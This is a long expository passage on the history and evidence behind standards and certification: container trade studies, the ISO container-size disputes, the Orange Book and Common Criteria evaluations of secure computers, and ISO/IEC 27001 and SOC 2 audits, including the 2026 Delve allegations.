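| Containerisable goods compared with other goods | 17.4% | 14.1% |

The 1,240 per cent figure combines three effects. In natural logarithms, trade between rich countries rose by an extra 0.987 in the first five-year period, 0.842 in the second and 0.766 in the third. The sum is 2.595, and e^2.595 is about 13.4, so trade was about 13.4 times what it would otherwise have been, an increase of 1,240 per cent. By the same method, a free-trade agreement raised trade by about 68 per cent.

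The estimate is an average over a very large number of separate trade flows, and it counts each flow equally, whatever its size. The median flow was worth just $78,000. World trade as a whole grew only about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990, so the estimate does not mean that containers multiplied it by 13.

Countries may also have built container terminals because trade was already growing. To test this, Bernhofen and colleagues examined the five years before each pair of countries had containers. In the sample of all countries, these pairs' trade was already growing faster than that of other pairs, by about 35 per cent over the period. Among rich countries, the main analysis found no difference, but some variations of it found that these pairs' trade had grown more slowly than that of others. The economists therefore attribute the additional trade to containers "only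 with caution".

The comparison between goods is more convincing because two countries that became friendlier or richer would probably trade more rice and more cars, but only the rice would fit into a container. Containerisable goods had no lead over other goods before containers arrived. Between rich countries, trade in them then rose 17.4 per cent relative to trade in other goods within five years, and the gap did not widen significantly after that. In the worldwide sample, the 14.1 per cent gain appeared only five to fifteen years after adoption.

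These smaller figures probably understate the total effect, because better ports and railways helped goods of all kinds and the comparison removes any benefit that all goods shared. The result also depends on the 1968 list. When the economists removed goods that the list classed as unsuitable but that often travelled in containers by 2003, the estimated ten-year gain for rich countries rose to 85 per cent.

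Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller's 2013 working paper of the same title estimated an increase of about 700 per cent over 20 years for rich countries and called it causal. It found no statistically significant difference between containerisable and other goods. The 2015 version has a larger headline figure but makes a weaker causal claim, and it relies more on the comparison between the two kinds of goods, which was inconclusive in the earlier paper.

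### Freight rates, ports and welfare

The economist David Hummels found in 2007 that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, even though containers are credited with creating so much trade. Containers did save money, but the oil price rises of the 1970s made fuel so expensive that shippers saw little of the saving.

But ocean freight was only part of the cost. A 1964 estimate for sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France, put the sea voyage at 24 per cent of the total and port costs at 49 per cent. A study of ocean rates could miss savings at the port, as well as faster delivery and less theft. Hummels suspected that the main gains might have come from better service. This is plausible but hard to test, because there are no reliable door-to-door prices from before and after containerization.

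Container ships are larger than their predecessors and need deeper water, so a port with naturally deep water could adapt more cheaply. Ducruet and colleagues studied 553 port cities and found that natural depth made no difference to the growth of shipping in the 1950s, but that from 1970 shipping grew more at the deeper ports. The increase was greatest where there was plenty of land to build on.

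On average, the extra shipping did not increase the local population. Terminals create noise and pollution and take up land that homes and other businesses could use, which may have cancelled out the benefits of better access to markets. By contrast, *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) found that US counties near container ports grew by an additional 70 per cent between 1950 and 2010. The United States may be unusual, because when Ducruet and colleagues left North America out of their sample, their estimated effect on population turned negative, though it was still not statistically significant.

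Ducruet and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that containers raised world welfare by 3.4 per cent, after allowing for these local costs. That is a very large gain for one change in transport. The 1,240 per cent figure is much higher because it measures trade, and a country can trade far more without becoming richer in the same proportion.

All these studies measure the effect of container shipping, and none isolates the effect of the standard. Most countries opened their first terminal after the main dimensions were settled, so there is no comparable group that adopted containers without a standard. The estimates combine the effect of agreeing on sizes with the effects of the boxes, the cranes, the larger ships and the new railway services. Sea-Land made money with its own 35-foot boxes on the Puerto Rico route, so some of the gains did not need a standard. The standard probably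 mattered more on international journeys, where a container often passes between companies.

### Two attempts at a bigger box

At first, TC 104 could revise its container dimensions fairly easily. In 1969 the American delegation proposed a height of 8 feet 6 inches, which shipping lines on the North Atlantic already used. By 1972 the committee had accepted it for 20-, 30- and 40-foot containers.

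Repeated talk of larger sizes worried developing countries, which had adopted the container late and feared that their new equipment would soon be obsolete. In UN discussions during the 1970s, they complained that TC 104 met only in industrial countries and asked for a treaty that would make ISO's container standards compulsory everywhere. The countries that had designed the container wanted to remain free to change its size. Defenders of ISO argued that standards had to keep up with technology and that each country should change at its own pace.

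In the early 1980s a US law allowed wider, taller and longer vehicles, and American delegates asked for larger containers to match. TC 104 set up a working group in 1982. Vince Grey, the committee's chairman, suggested widening the container from 8 feet to 8 feet 6 inches. He also wanted separate designs for different kinds of transport, because trucks and trains were carrying heavy boxes built to survive storms at sea.

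Shipping lines objected to the cost. European and developing countries pointed out that the proposed wider box, at 2,591 mm, would be illegal on their roads. Switzerland had only reluctantly raised its limit from 2,500 to 2,550 mm. In 1985 the committee decided that the dimensions did not need to change and dissolved the group.

The Americans tried again in 1987. This time the working group based the container's dimensions on the pallets it would carry. Its 1991 draft described a container 49 feet long, 8 feet 6 inches wide and 9 feet 6 inches high, with a half-length version. By its outside measurements, the full-length box had 45 per cent more volume than a 40-foot box 8 feet 6 inches high. It had extra fittings in the same positions as those on top of a 40-foot container, so that existing lifting gear could pick it up.

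Before putting the draft to a vote, the committee waited for a worldwide survey of the consequences. Egyedi reports that the survey, published in 1994, found obstacles almost everywhere:

- Most container ships could not hold the new box in their cells.
- The legs of many gantry cranes stood too close together for it to pass between them.
- Vessels on the Rhine would have lost capacity, and bridges ruled out stacking the boxes any higher.
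- A 60-foot railway wagon would have carried one 49-foot box and 11 feet of empty space.

The expected profits were marginal. The UN and the European Commission opposed the larger sizes, and TC 104 gave them up.

In 1963 delegates had argued mainly about roads and railways that were older than the container, but thirty years later many of the obstacles were ships, cranes and wagons that companies had built to fit it. This is lock-in, but it does not mean that the committee made a mistake. The survey included the cost of replacing working equipment, and a new box that brings only marginal profits may not be worth that cost.

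### Working around the standard

European railways and hauliers found another way to carry pallets. In the late 1960s the German railways introduced the swap body, a box 2,500 mm wide with folding legs that let a truck leave it standing without a crane. It was lighter than an ISO container and wide enough for two rows of the common pallets. The European standards body CEN completed a standard for it in 1992. Early swap bodies could not be stacked, but newer ones can, and they have corner fittings that suit ISO lifting equipment. Europe thus gained a better box for land transport without anyone having to replace a ship, but it ended up with two systems.

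American companies often repack the cargo instead. Levinson explains in *Locked In* that a considerable share of US domestic freight now travels in 53-foot containers, which are generally not allowed on roads outside North America. Warehouses near some American ports unload imports from 40-foot containers and pack them into 53-foot ones. Two of the longer containers hold as much as three 40-foot ones, partly because American law also allows them to be wider, so two trucks can replace three. The railway company BNSF plans to spend $1.5 billion on a yard that will do the same for containers arriving by train.

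Levinson observes that repacking seems to defeat the purpose of the container, which was to reduce handling. It still makes sense for any one company, because repacking costs less than running the extra trucks, and no importer can persuade the owners of about 5,500 container ships to rebuild them. Ships carry some 45-foot and 48-foot containers, but carrying 53-foot ones has not been profitable.

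Parts of the standard still change. BIC's *Key ISO Standards* records that ISO issued a new edition of its main standard on container dimensions in January 2020 and amended it in February 2022. ISO also amended the tests for general cargo containers in June 2024, and it eventually added the 9-foot-6 height that it had turned down in 1985. Height is easier to change than length or width because the corner fittings stay in the same places when seen from above, so the same crane can lift the taller box and the same guides can hold it in the ship. Low tunnels and bridges may still require special wagons or trailers. A hold 60 feet deep takes seven boxes of 8 feet 6 inches or six of 9 feet 6 inches, with nearly the same total space for cargo.

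## Government testing of secure computers, since 1970

Shipping lines gained from matching one another's containers, but a computer maker gains little from stronger security if its customers cannot tell which machines are secure. The US Defense Department tried to solve this problem by publishing criteria for secure computers, testing products against them and steering government purchases towards those that passed.

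### The Ware report

Early computers ran one person's program at a time, so an agency could protect its secrets by locking the computer room. In the 1960s time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, and one user's program might read another user's data. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts how a defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe that it also used for a classified aircraft project. The Defense Department realised it had no policy on such sharing.

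In October 1967 the US Department of Defense set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the Rand Corporation. The resulting Defense Science Board report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report, concluded that the technology of the time could not protect classified information on a computer that people without security clearance also used. According to its preface, everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library, but the department restricted its circulation and released it to the public only in 1979.

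This was a problem for the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which wanted everyone on the same computer even though its flights, mostly unclassified, were occasionally secret. In 1972 a second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Every team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded. The panel recommended building systems around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach data, resists tampering and is small enough for experts to analyse completely.

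At first the government paid research contractors to build secure computers. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, pushed for manufacturers to build security into their ordinary products instead. *New vistas on info-system security* describes the bargain struck in late 1980, under which industry would pay for the development and the government would test the results at no charge.

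Walker proposed a testing centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, because the National Security Agency (NSA) was used to working in secret and telling suppliers exactly what to build. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. The centre opened in 1981 as part of the NSA.

### The classes of the Orange Book

The centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in August 1983, and the Defense Department reissued it as a military standard in December 1985. People called it the Orange Book after its cover. It sorted products into seven classes, each of which included the requirements of the classes below it. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions.

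| Class | Main requirement added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for products that failed to reach a higher class) | – |
| C1 | Passwords and basic control over who can open a file | 1 |
| C2 | A record of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules and a search for hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
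| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

Suppose Ann keeps a file on a C2 system. She can let Bob read it and keep everybody else out. The system makes them both log in and can record who opened the file and when. If Ann deletes the file, the system must prevent the next user of that storage space from recovering its contents. But Ann can share the file with anyone she likes, and so can a malicious program she runs by mistake.

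From B1 upwards, the system itself enforces the rules. It labels Ann's file "secret" and stops anyone with a lower clearance from reading it. It also stops a program working with secret data from writing to a file with a lower label, so the malicious program cannot simply copy the secret into a file an uncleared accomplice could read.

The program could still send signals. Many systems prevent one user from changing a file while another is reading it. The malicious program could open a shared unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, while the accomplice repeatedly tried to change the file and noted when the system refused. Specialists call this a covert channel, and B2 was the first class that required developers to look for such channels. The Department of Defense (1985) considered a channel fast if it carried more than 100 bits per second and acceptable in most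 settings if it carried less than 1. A page of 2,000 characters takes up about 16,000 bits, so it would leak in under three minutes at 100 bits per second and in about four and a half hours at 1 bit per second.

An A1 system had the same functions as a B3 system, but its developer had to write the design in a mathematical language and show that the design obeyed a formal model of the security rules. This verification did not cover the program code. In the early 1980s a specialist could verify about two to six lines of code a day. The core of the first A1 system, Honeywell's SCOMP, had roughly 10,000 lines, which one specialist would have needed between 1,700 and 5,000 working days to verify.

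The computer scientists Boyer and Moore called it a "travesty" to verify a design without verifying the program. Peter Neumann, who worked on such proofs at the research institute SRI, replied that proofs of the code were irrelevant if the design was wrong. He added that by the time anyone had proved everything, the manufacturer would be three or four releases ahead.

### How an evaluation worked

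The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ* (1996), written by the NSA unit that tested the products, sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer submitted a proposal. NSA staff considered whether defence and intelligence agencies would buy the product and whether it could plausibly meet the criteria.
2. Evaluators looked at the design and the documents. If these were incomplete, the manufacturer could get advice on how to improve them.
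3. About five evaluators spent seven to ten days, usually at the manufacturer's offices, deciding whether the product was ready.
4. The manufacturer trained the evaluation team, which then analysed the hardware, software and documents. The team ran the manufacturer's tests and some of its own.
5. Senior evaluators reviewed the findings. If they were satisfied, the NSA added the product to its Evaluated Products List.

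For the C classes, the Orange Book suggested that a team of at least two people devise at least five attempts to get round the security and spend at least 20 hours at the machine. For A1, it suggested at least three people, at least 25 attempts and at least 50 hours per person.

The NSA charged no fee, but the manufacturer paid for travel, for training the evaluators, for its engineers' time and for any redesign. A C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year from the end of step 3. Ideally, step 3 took place eight months before the product went on sale, so even a rating issued on schedule came about four months after the launch. Evaluations at the higher classes took longer. The NSA's centre spent five years on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, before rating it A1 in 1991.

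Disagreements about what the criteria meant caused further delay. An early draft named real products as examples for each class, but the final version left them out. IBM's RACF, one of the C2 examples, received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much. By the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding detailed design documents even for C2 products. Lipner says manufacturers hired people to write these for the evaluators, but that their own programmers did not use them. In a 1988 online discussion, one contributor defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant to security.

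A rating applied to one version of a product on specified hardware. Manufacturers could keep the rating for a new version by having their own trained analysts study each change, subject to the NSA's approval. This was much quicker than a fresh evaluation, but someone still had to justify every change.

The evaluators themselves used a rated system that became obsolete. They communicated with manufacturers through Dockmaster, a computer running Multics, an operating system with a B2 rating. By 1996 the Trusted Product Evaluation Program called it a very old platform and kept its website on a different machine because Multics lacked the necessary network features.

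### "C2 by '92"

The NSA expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up to the B and A classes as demand grew, but that demand never developed. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and did not break even. Its marketing staff later estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3.

In 1981, Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a system aimed at A1, and it began full field tests in late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models, and many customers were replacing shared machines with individual workstations. Export controls would also have restricted foreign sales. The company cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner managed the project, so his scepticism about the high classes comes partly from having tried to sell a system designed to meet one.

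MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Development and evaluation took so long that secure products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Government buyers asked for strong security, then waived the requirement and chose something cheaper and newer. With so few sales, the cost of each secure system rose further.

The criteria also suited few customers outside the military. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about keeping them secret, and they had no system of clearances. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticised the Orange Book for saying little about networks and giving manufacturers no reward for security features that it did not specifically require. Even some military users struggled with the mandatory secrecy rules, which a Navy experiment with email found almost unusable.

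The government then lowered its aim. A 1987 policy gave federal agencies five years to provide C2-level protection on shared computers that handled classified or sensitive information, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Manufacturers had been completing two to four evaluations a year across all classes. The number rose to six in 1992 and 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline.

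Agencies seem to have followed the rule largely by default. Most manufacturers put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, and Lipner says it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial operating system that had not been evaluated. This is better evidence of what agencies bought than of how they used it. An agency could buy a C2 product and then run it on different hardware or switch off the logs, and it would no longer have the system the evaluators had tested.

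The purchasing rule probably worked better than the earlier strategy because C2 was close to what manufacturers already sold. C2's main features, such as individual logins and control over who may open a file, are now common. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them without the rule.

### The Common Criteria

The NSA evaluated only American manufacturers' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. An American company selling to both American and European governments might need two evaluations of the same product. The United States, Canada and several European countries therefore combined their criteria. They released a first version of the Common Criteria in January 1996, and ISO and IEC later adopted it as ISO/IEC 15408.

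Under the Orange Book, a product could earn a high rating only if it had elaborate functions and had been checked thoroughly. Critics, especially in Britain, pointed out that this denied high ratings to simple products that evaluators could examine very thoroughly. The Common Criteria separates what a product does from how thoroughly it is checked.

A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall, and usually comes from a group of buyers or a government. A security target is the manufacturer's statement of what its product does, and it may or may not follow a profile. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked those claims. At EAL1 they mainly test whether the functions work as described. EAL4 adds a closer look at the design and some of the source code, and EAL7 requires formal verification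 of the design. A product with modest claims can therefore have a higher EAL than one with ambitious claims.

This is more flexible than the Orange Book but harder for buyers to understand. One of the people behind the Orange Book told MacKenzie and Pottinger that its single scale was deliberate, so that an average programme manager could use it without knowing the details. He feared that people who could choose their own requirements would "get hurt real bad".

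Under the mutual recognition agreement, countries accept one another's certificates, much as they accept the safety plate on a container. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations and another nine accepted the results. The agreement at first covered certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 it has generally covered them only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation follows a profile that the member countries have developed together.

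The United States also moved security evaluations from government evaluators to commercial laboratories. The manufacturer chooses an accredited laboratory and negotiates the price, and a body managed by the NSA reviews the results. From July 2002, a federal policy required agencies to use evaluated products in national security systems, though they could postpone compliance when no suitable product was available.

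### What the Windows 2000 certificate covered

Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 in October 2002. In July 2003 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in how the system handled messages from other computers. In August the Blaster worm used this flaw to infect unpatched machines without needing a password.

The certificate's claims were accurate. Evaluators had confirmed that a particular version of Windows 2000, with specified updates, met the requirements of EAL4 and had functions such as logins, file permissions and audit logs. They had also checked that Microsoft had a procedure for correcting flaws.

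But the evaluation followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which carried the C2 requirements over into the Common Criteria. This profile assumed that users were not hostile and that any other computers on the network were under the same management. It covered casual or accidental attempts to break the rules. It did not cover determined attackers on the internet, and evaluation at EAL4 did not extend it to them.

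Patches created another problem. Customers who installed the July 2003 patch were safer, but they no longer ran the exact version that the evaluators had examined. Those who kept the certified version were vulnerable to the worm.

The GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, quotes the government's own position that a product's presence on the official list of certified products does not by itself mean that the product is secure. A buyer who saw only "EAL4" could easily have assumed that it was.

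### The defence of certification and the move to narrower profiles

Manufacturers, laboratories and agencies told GAO that evaluations uncovered flaws, which manufacturers then fixed, and that evaluations sometimes improved how companies developed software. But nobody had measured whether the scheme made products more secure, and GAO recommended that officials start measuring this. Agencies also had trouble finding what they needed on the list. According to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), a news report on the review, often only older versions of a product were certified.

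Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic of the scheme, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that it was sound and no worse than other kinds of inspection, but not cost-effective. Lipner writes that when independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others.

Smart cards are the defenders' best example. The chip in a bank card or passport does only a few things, and its main job is to keep a key secret, even from someone holding the card. Laboratories can attack a chip directly, for instance by measuring its power consumption while it uses the key. Manufacturers commonly obtain certificates at EAL4 to EAL6 with the most demanding level of attack testing. Banks and governments buy these chips in very large numbers and often insist on a certificate, so the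 cost per card is small. An operating system does far more and changes every month, which makes a thorough evaluation harder and less useful.

From about 2005 some member countries began to question the process for ordinary commercial products. They eventually decided that studying piles of design documents brought no benefit. They turned to narrow profiles that specify security features and the tests for each one, which makes evaluations more predictable and lets buyers compare products. In March 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's main subject, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It now evaluates products only against profiles it has approved. Passing a test of specified features is still weak evidence that the rest of the product has no flaws, but it implies less about the whole product than the old evaluations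 seemed to.

The European Union has kept more of the original approach. Its scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. It is voluntary unless another law requires a certificate, and it offers two levels, "substantial" and "high". A certificate normally lasts at most five years, during which the manufacturer must monitor and deal with newly discovered vulnerabilities. The authorities can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer fails to do so.

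## Certifying how organisations manage security, since 1993

A computer that has passed every government test offers little protection if its owner never closes the accounts of people who have left. Product evaluation could not deal with this kind of carelessness, so from the early 1990s Britain also developed standards for how organisations look after their information. According to Secureframe's *The History of ISO 27001*, both approaches began with the Department of Trade and Industry, which asked its Commercial Computer Security Centre for criteria for judging products, which led to a forerunner of the Common Criteria, and for a code of good practice.

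The Common Criteria is for testing products, whereas a management standard deals with the people, procedures and premises around systems already in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explained this difference in *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002), a set of questions and answers.

### From a British code to an international standard

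The code of practice appeared in 1993, and High Table's *The History of ISO 27001* identifies it as DISC PD003. The British Standards Institution (BSI) turned it into a British standard, BS 7799, in 1995. The standard listed recommendations, such as locking up equipment, controlling access and preparing for disasters. BSI later added a second part with requirements for an information security management system, the policies and routines an organisation uses to identify and deal with its risks.

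Part 1 used "should" for its recommendations, while Part 2 used "shall" for its requirements. An auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring a recommendation, so companies could be certified only against Part 2.

Von Solms (1999) argued in *Information security management* that, with electronic commerce, one company's poor security could harm the companies it dealt with. A company therefore had some reason to want its partners to follow such a standard. The British government also promoted the standard. Pinsent Masons reported in *New security guidelines for e-commerce* that a minister, Stephen Timms, recommended a new edition of Part 2, which BSI had aligned with the standards for quality and environmental management.

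BSI says in *Information Security* (2002) that it led the campaign for international adoption. It also had a commercial interest in the result. GIAC, an American body that certifies security professionals, lists BSI's own certification business among six firms that Britain's accreditation service had approved to audit companies against BS 7799.

BSI submitted only Part 1 to ISO and IEC, using a "fast track" that lets an existing standard skip the early drafting stages and go to a vote. It passed in August 2000. The CIO magazine article *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* reports that many small countries supported it, but that Britain was the only supporter in the G7, the group of seven large industrial economies. Each country has one vote, so the small countries could outvote the large ones. The result fitted ISO's definition of consensus poorly. According to ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international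 information security standard* (2000), the committee planned to discuss the comments in Tokyo that November, after the vote. ISO and IEC published the standard as ISO/IEC 17799 in December.

Some of the objections were about national interest, since Canada and Germany had competing standards and the United States had NIST's publications. Others were about the process, and SC Media's *ISO 17799* records the complaint that the fast track left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards. Critics also said that the document told managers what to do but not how, and that it made security look like a checklist. The editors responded to the last complaint by moving the checklists to an appendix.

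Many national bodies would have accepted the text as a technical report, a guideline that nobody claims to conform to. Alicia Clay, who represented NIST on the committee that edited the standard, told CIO that it read more like a technical report than a standard. NIST thought the text was not detailed enough to support a thorough security review or a certification scheme, and the United States pressed for a major revision. But Clay also saw an advantage in the vagueness, because she thought a definitive standard would have been harder for American companies to work with.

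Companies wanted certificates anyway, and some consultancies offered to certify them against ISO/IEC 17799. The consultancies could do this only by rewriting its recommendations as requirements or by quietly using BS 7799 instead. Even *Securing the Security Standard*, published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, told businesses that "ISO17799 accreditation" could help them win contracts.

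Backhouse, Hsu and Silva (2006), in *Circuits of power in creating de jure standards*, use this history to study politics in standard-setting. They attribute the outcome to the interaction of outside events, powerful agents, their resources, the meanings people attached to the standard, and membership of the right groups. This fits the vote better than a purely technical explanation would, because BSI had a finished text, government support and a seat in the organisation that would decide, while its opponents each preferred a different document.

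ISO and IEC adopted the second part in 2005 as ISO/IEC 27001, which gave companies an international standard they could be certified against. The code of practice became ISO/IEC 27002. Revisions in 2013 and 2022 reduced the list of security measures, known as controls, from 133 to 114 and then to 93, mostly by merging them. The revisions also added newer subjects such as cloud services.

### How a company gets its certificate

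Suppose a company with 40 employees sells payroll software, and a large customer asks it for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The company first chooses the scope, meaning which parts of the business the management system will cover, and decides to include all of them.

The company then assesses its risks. The standard requires a consistent method but lets the company choose it. This company scores each risk's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and decides to act on any risk that scores 10 or more.

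| Risk | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a laptop with payslips on it | 4 | 4 | 16 | Encrypt every laptop |
| A former employee can still log in | 3 | 5 | 15 | Close accounts on the last working day |
| A flood closes the office | 1 | 2 | 2 | Accept, since staff can work from home |

If the company had decided to act only on scores above 16, it could have accepted all three risks. An auditor would probably object to a payroll business doing this, but the standard sets no maximum for acceptable risk. The payment-card industry's rules are much more prescriptive and list specific protections.

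Next the company writes a Statement of Applicability. It records which of the 93 controls the company needs, why, and whether they are in place. The company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. Here it leaves out the one on outsourced software development, because its own staff write all its software.

The certifier's audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and looks for evidence that they do what the documents describe, for example by choosing ten former employees and checking when their accounts were closed. The company must correct any serious failure before it can be certified.

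Auditors work from samples, so they can miss mistakes. If 30 people left during the year and the company forgot to close three of their accounts, an auditor who checks ten of the 30 accounts at random has a 28 per cent chance of missing all three.

The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit every year. The .cy Registry, which runs Cyprus's internet domain, announced in May 2026 that its yearly audit had found no failures. To renew the certificate at the end of the three years, the company goes through a fuller audit. CIRQ's *Research Results* (2025), the record of a market research firm's certificate, shows that the certificate was first issued in December 2022, was renewed in December 2025 and expires in December 2028.

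### A valid certificate that covers little

The payroll company could have saved money by choosing a narrower scope, such as "the operation of the hosting platform". The auditor would examine only the servers and the engineers who run them. But suppose the customer support team, which is outside the scope, can open any payslip to answer questions. A criminal who tricks someone on that team into revealing a password can read the salaries of every customer's staff, even though the certificate is genuine and the hosting platform meets the standard.

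The standard does limit this somewhat. A company must consider how the part inside the scope depends on the parts outside it, so a good auditor would ask who else can log in to the platform. The company could answer that it treats the support team as an outside supplier and has given it rules. The auditor would check that the rules exist, but might spend little or no time finding out whether the support staff are easy to trick.

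Real scopes vary widely. The certificate that TÜV SÜD (2025) issued to DIN, Germany's national standards body, covers the development, operation and support of digital platforms for managing standards. IBM's, from Bureau Veritas, covers the global development and operation of its software, infrastructure, consulting and research, as well as its internal computing. Both scopes are legitimate, and a narrow one may include everything a particular customer cares about. But both organisations can call themselves "ISO 27001 certified", and a customer has to read the certificates to see the difference. To learn which controls apply, the customer also needs the Statement of Applicability, which the certificate refers to but does not include.

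### How many organisations have one

Companies were slow to take up certification at first. In *Information Security Standards*, Ezingeard and Birchall studied 18 British companies certified to the 2002 edition of BS 7799-2. These were a fifth of all the companies certified at the time, which implies a total of only about 90. The total grew quickly after the standard became international.

| End of year | Valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates | Sites covered |
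|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7,732 | – |
| 2008 | 9,246 | – |
| 2020 | 44,486 | 84,166 |
| 2022 | 71,549 | 120,128 |
| 2024 | 96,709 | 179,877 |

The first two figures come from ISO (2009), and those for 2020 and 2022 come from later editions of ISO's yearly survey. The last comes from GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarises the most recent edition. In 2022 China had the most certificates, ahead of Japan and Britain.

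The long-term growth is real, but changes from one year to the next may not be. ISO used to ask accredited certifiers for their totals, so the result depended on how many replied, as the certification company APMG International points out. The 2024 figures come from a central database of accredited certificates. The count for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, for example, fell by a third between 2022 and 2023, then rose by 76 per cent in 2024. Hundreds of thousands of firms are unlikely to have dropped their certificates and taken them up again a year later. The survey also leaves out certificates from unaccredited certifiers, so it understates the total number.

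Part of the growth comes from companies passing the requirement on to their suppliers. In *Delve into compliance theatre*, the software writer Patrick McKenzie describes security compliance schemes as "designed to be viral". A bank asks its payroll supplier for proof of good security, and the payroll supplier, to satisfy its own auditor, asks the firm that hosts its servers for the same. Certifiers also encourage clients to buy more certifications. BSI recommends that holders of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates go on to ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI.

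### Whether certified organisations are safer

*The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (2021), a systematic review of 15 years of academic work, sorts the research into five areas. Only one covers the possible outcomes of certification. The others cover companies' motives, problems with implementation, the standard's relation to other standards, and the context in which firms adopt it.

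The effect of certification on security is hard to measure because companies choose whether to be certified, and those that do may already be more secure. Suppose that 2 per cent of certified firms have a serious breach each year, compared with 5 per cent of uncertified ones. Certification would appear to prevent 60 per cent of breaches. But suppose that 80 per cent of the certified firms already had a security team, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and that a firm's yearly risk is 1 per cent with a team and 6 per cent without one, whether or not it is certified. The certified group would then have a breach rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 per cent, and the uncertified group 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 per cent. Security teams would explain the whole difference.

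The bias can also make certification look less effective than it is. A firm may seek a certificate because it has just had a breach, and one that starts keeping proper logs will discover incidents it would have missed before. Studies of profits are also hard to interpret, because successful firms can more easily afford an audit, and a certificate that wins contracts may raise sales without making data safer. A more convincing study would compare firms before and after certification with similar firms that were certified later, ideally where a customer's new rule determined when they were certified.

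Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, offers more direct evidence. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. At the basic level, a company answers a questionnaire, which an outside assessor reviews. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, the scheme does not let a company decide which protections it needs.

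The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance. Claims are a better measure than a survey of managers' opinions, since an insured company that loses money has a good reason to report it. But companies that apply for the scheme are probably more careful to begin with. To explain the entire gap, that carefulness would have to make them 12.5 times less likely to claim even without the scheme, which seems too large an effect. Many small British organisations also receive free insurance with their certificate, and a company that never chose its policy may forget to claim on it. The protections probably prevent a good many incidents, but I would not rely on the figure of 92 per cent.

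### Who pays the auditor

A company chooses and pays its own certifier, so it can switch to another if the first is too strict. The customers who rely on the certificate have no say in the choice. The same problem affects SOC 2, a security report that American business customers often request. For this report, an accountant examines a company's controls and gives an opinion on them, following standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

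Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for these examinations, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes how some vendors send their clients to networks of small accounting firms, a few of which may sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a firm would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". O'Brien has an interest in saying this because his firm competes with the cheaper ones, but the AICPA was worried enough to act.

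In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, of producing fraudulent audit reports and inventing evidence of board meetings and tests. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine Inc., that the writer drew on what were said to be hundreds of leaked SOC 2 reports with identical wording. The writer also alleged that Delve used "certification mills" that approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the accusations also covered ISO/IEC 27001.

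Delve disputed the claims, saying that its templates were only starting points, that reports based on common standards naturally overlap, and that clients could choose their own auditor or use one from its network of independent, accredited firms. Some people suspected that a competitor was behind the accusations, and in May Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described them as allegations. But one client, Wispr Flow, carried out an internal audit and found gaps "between policy and implementation".

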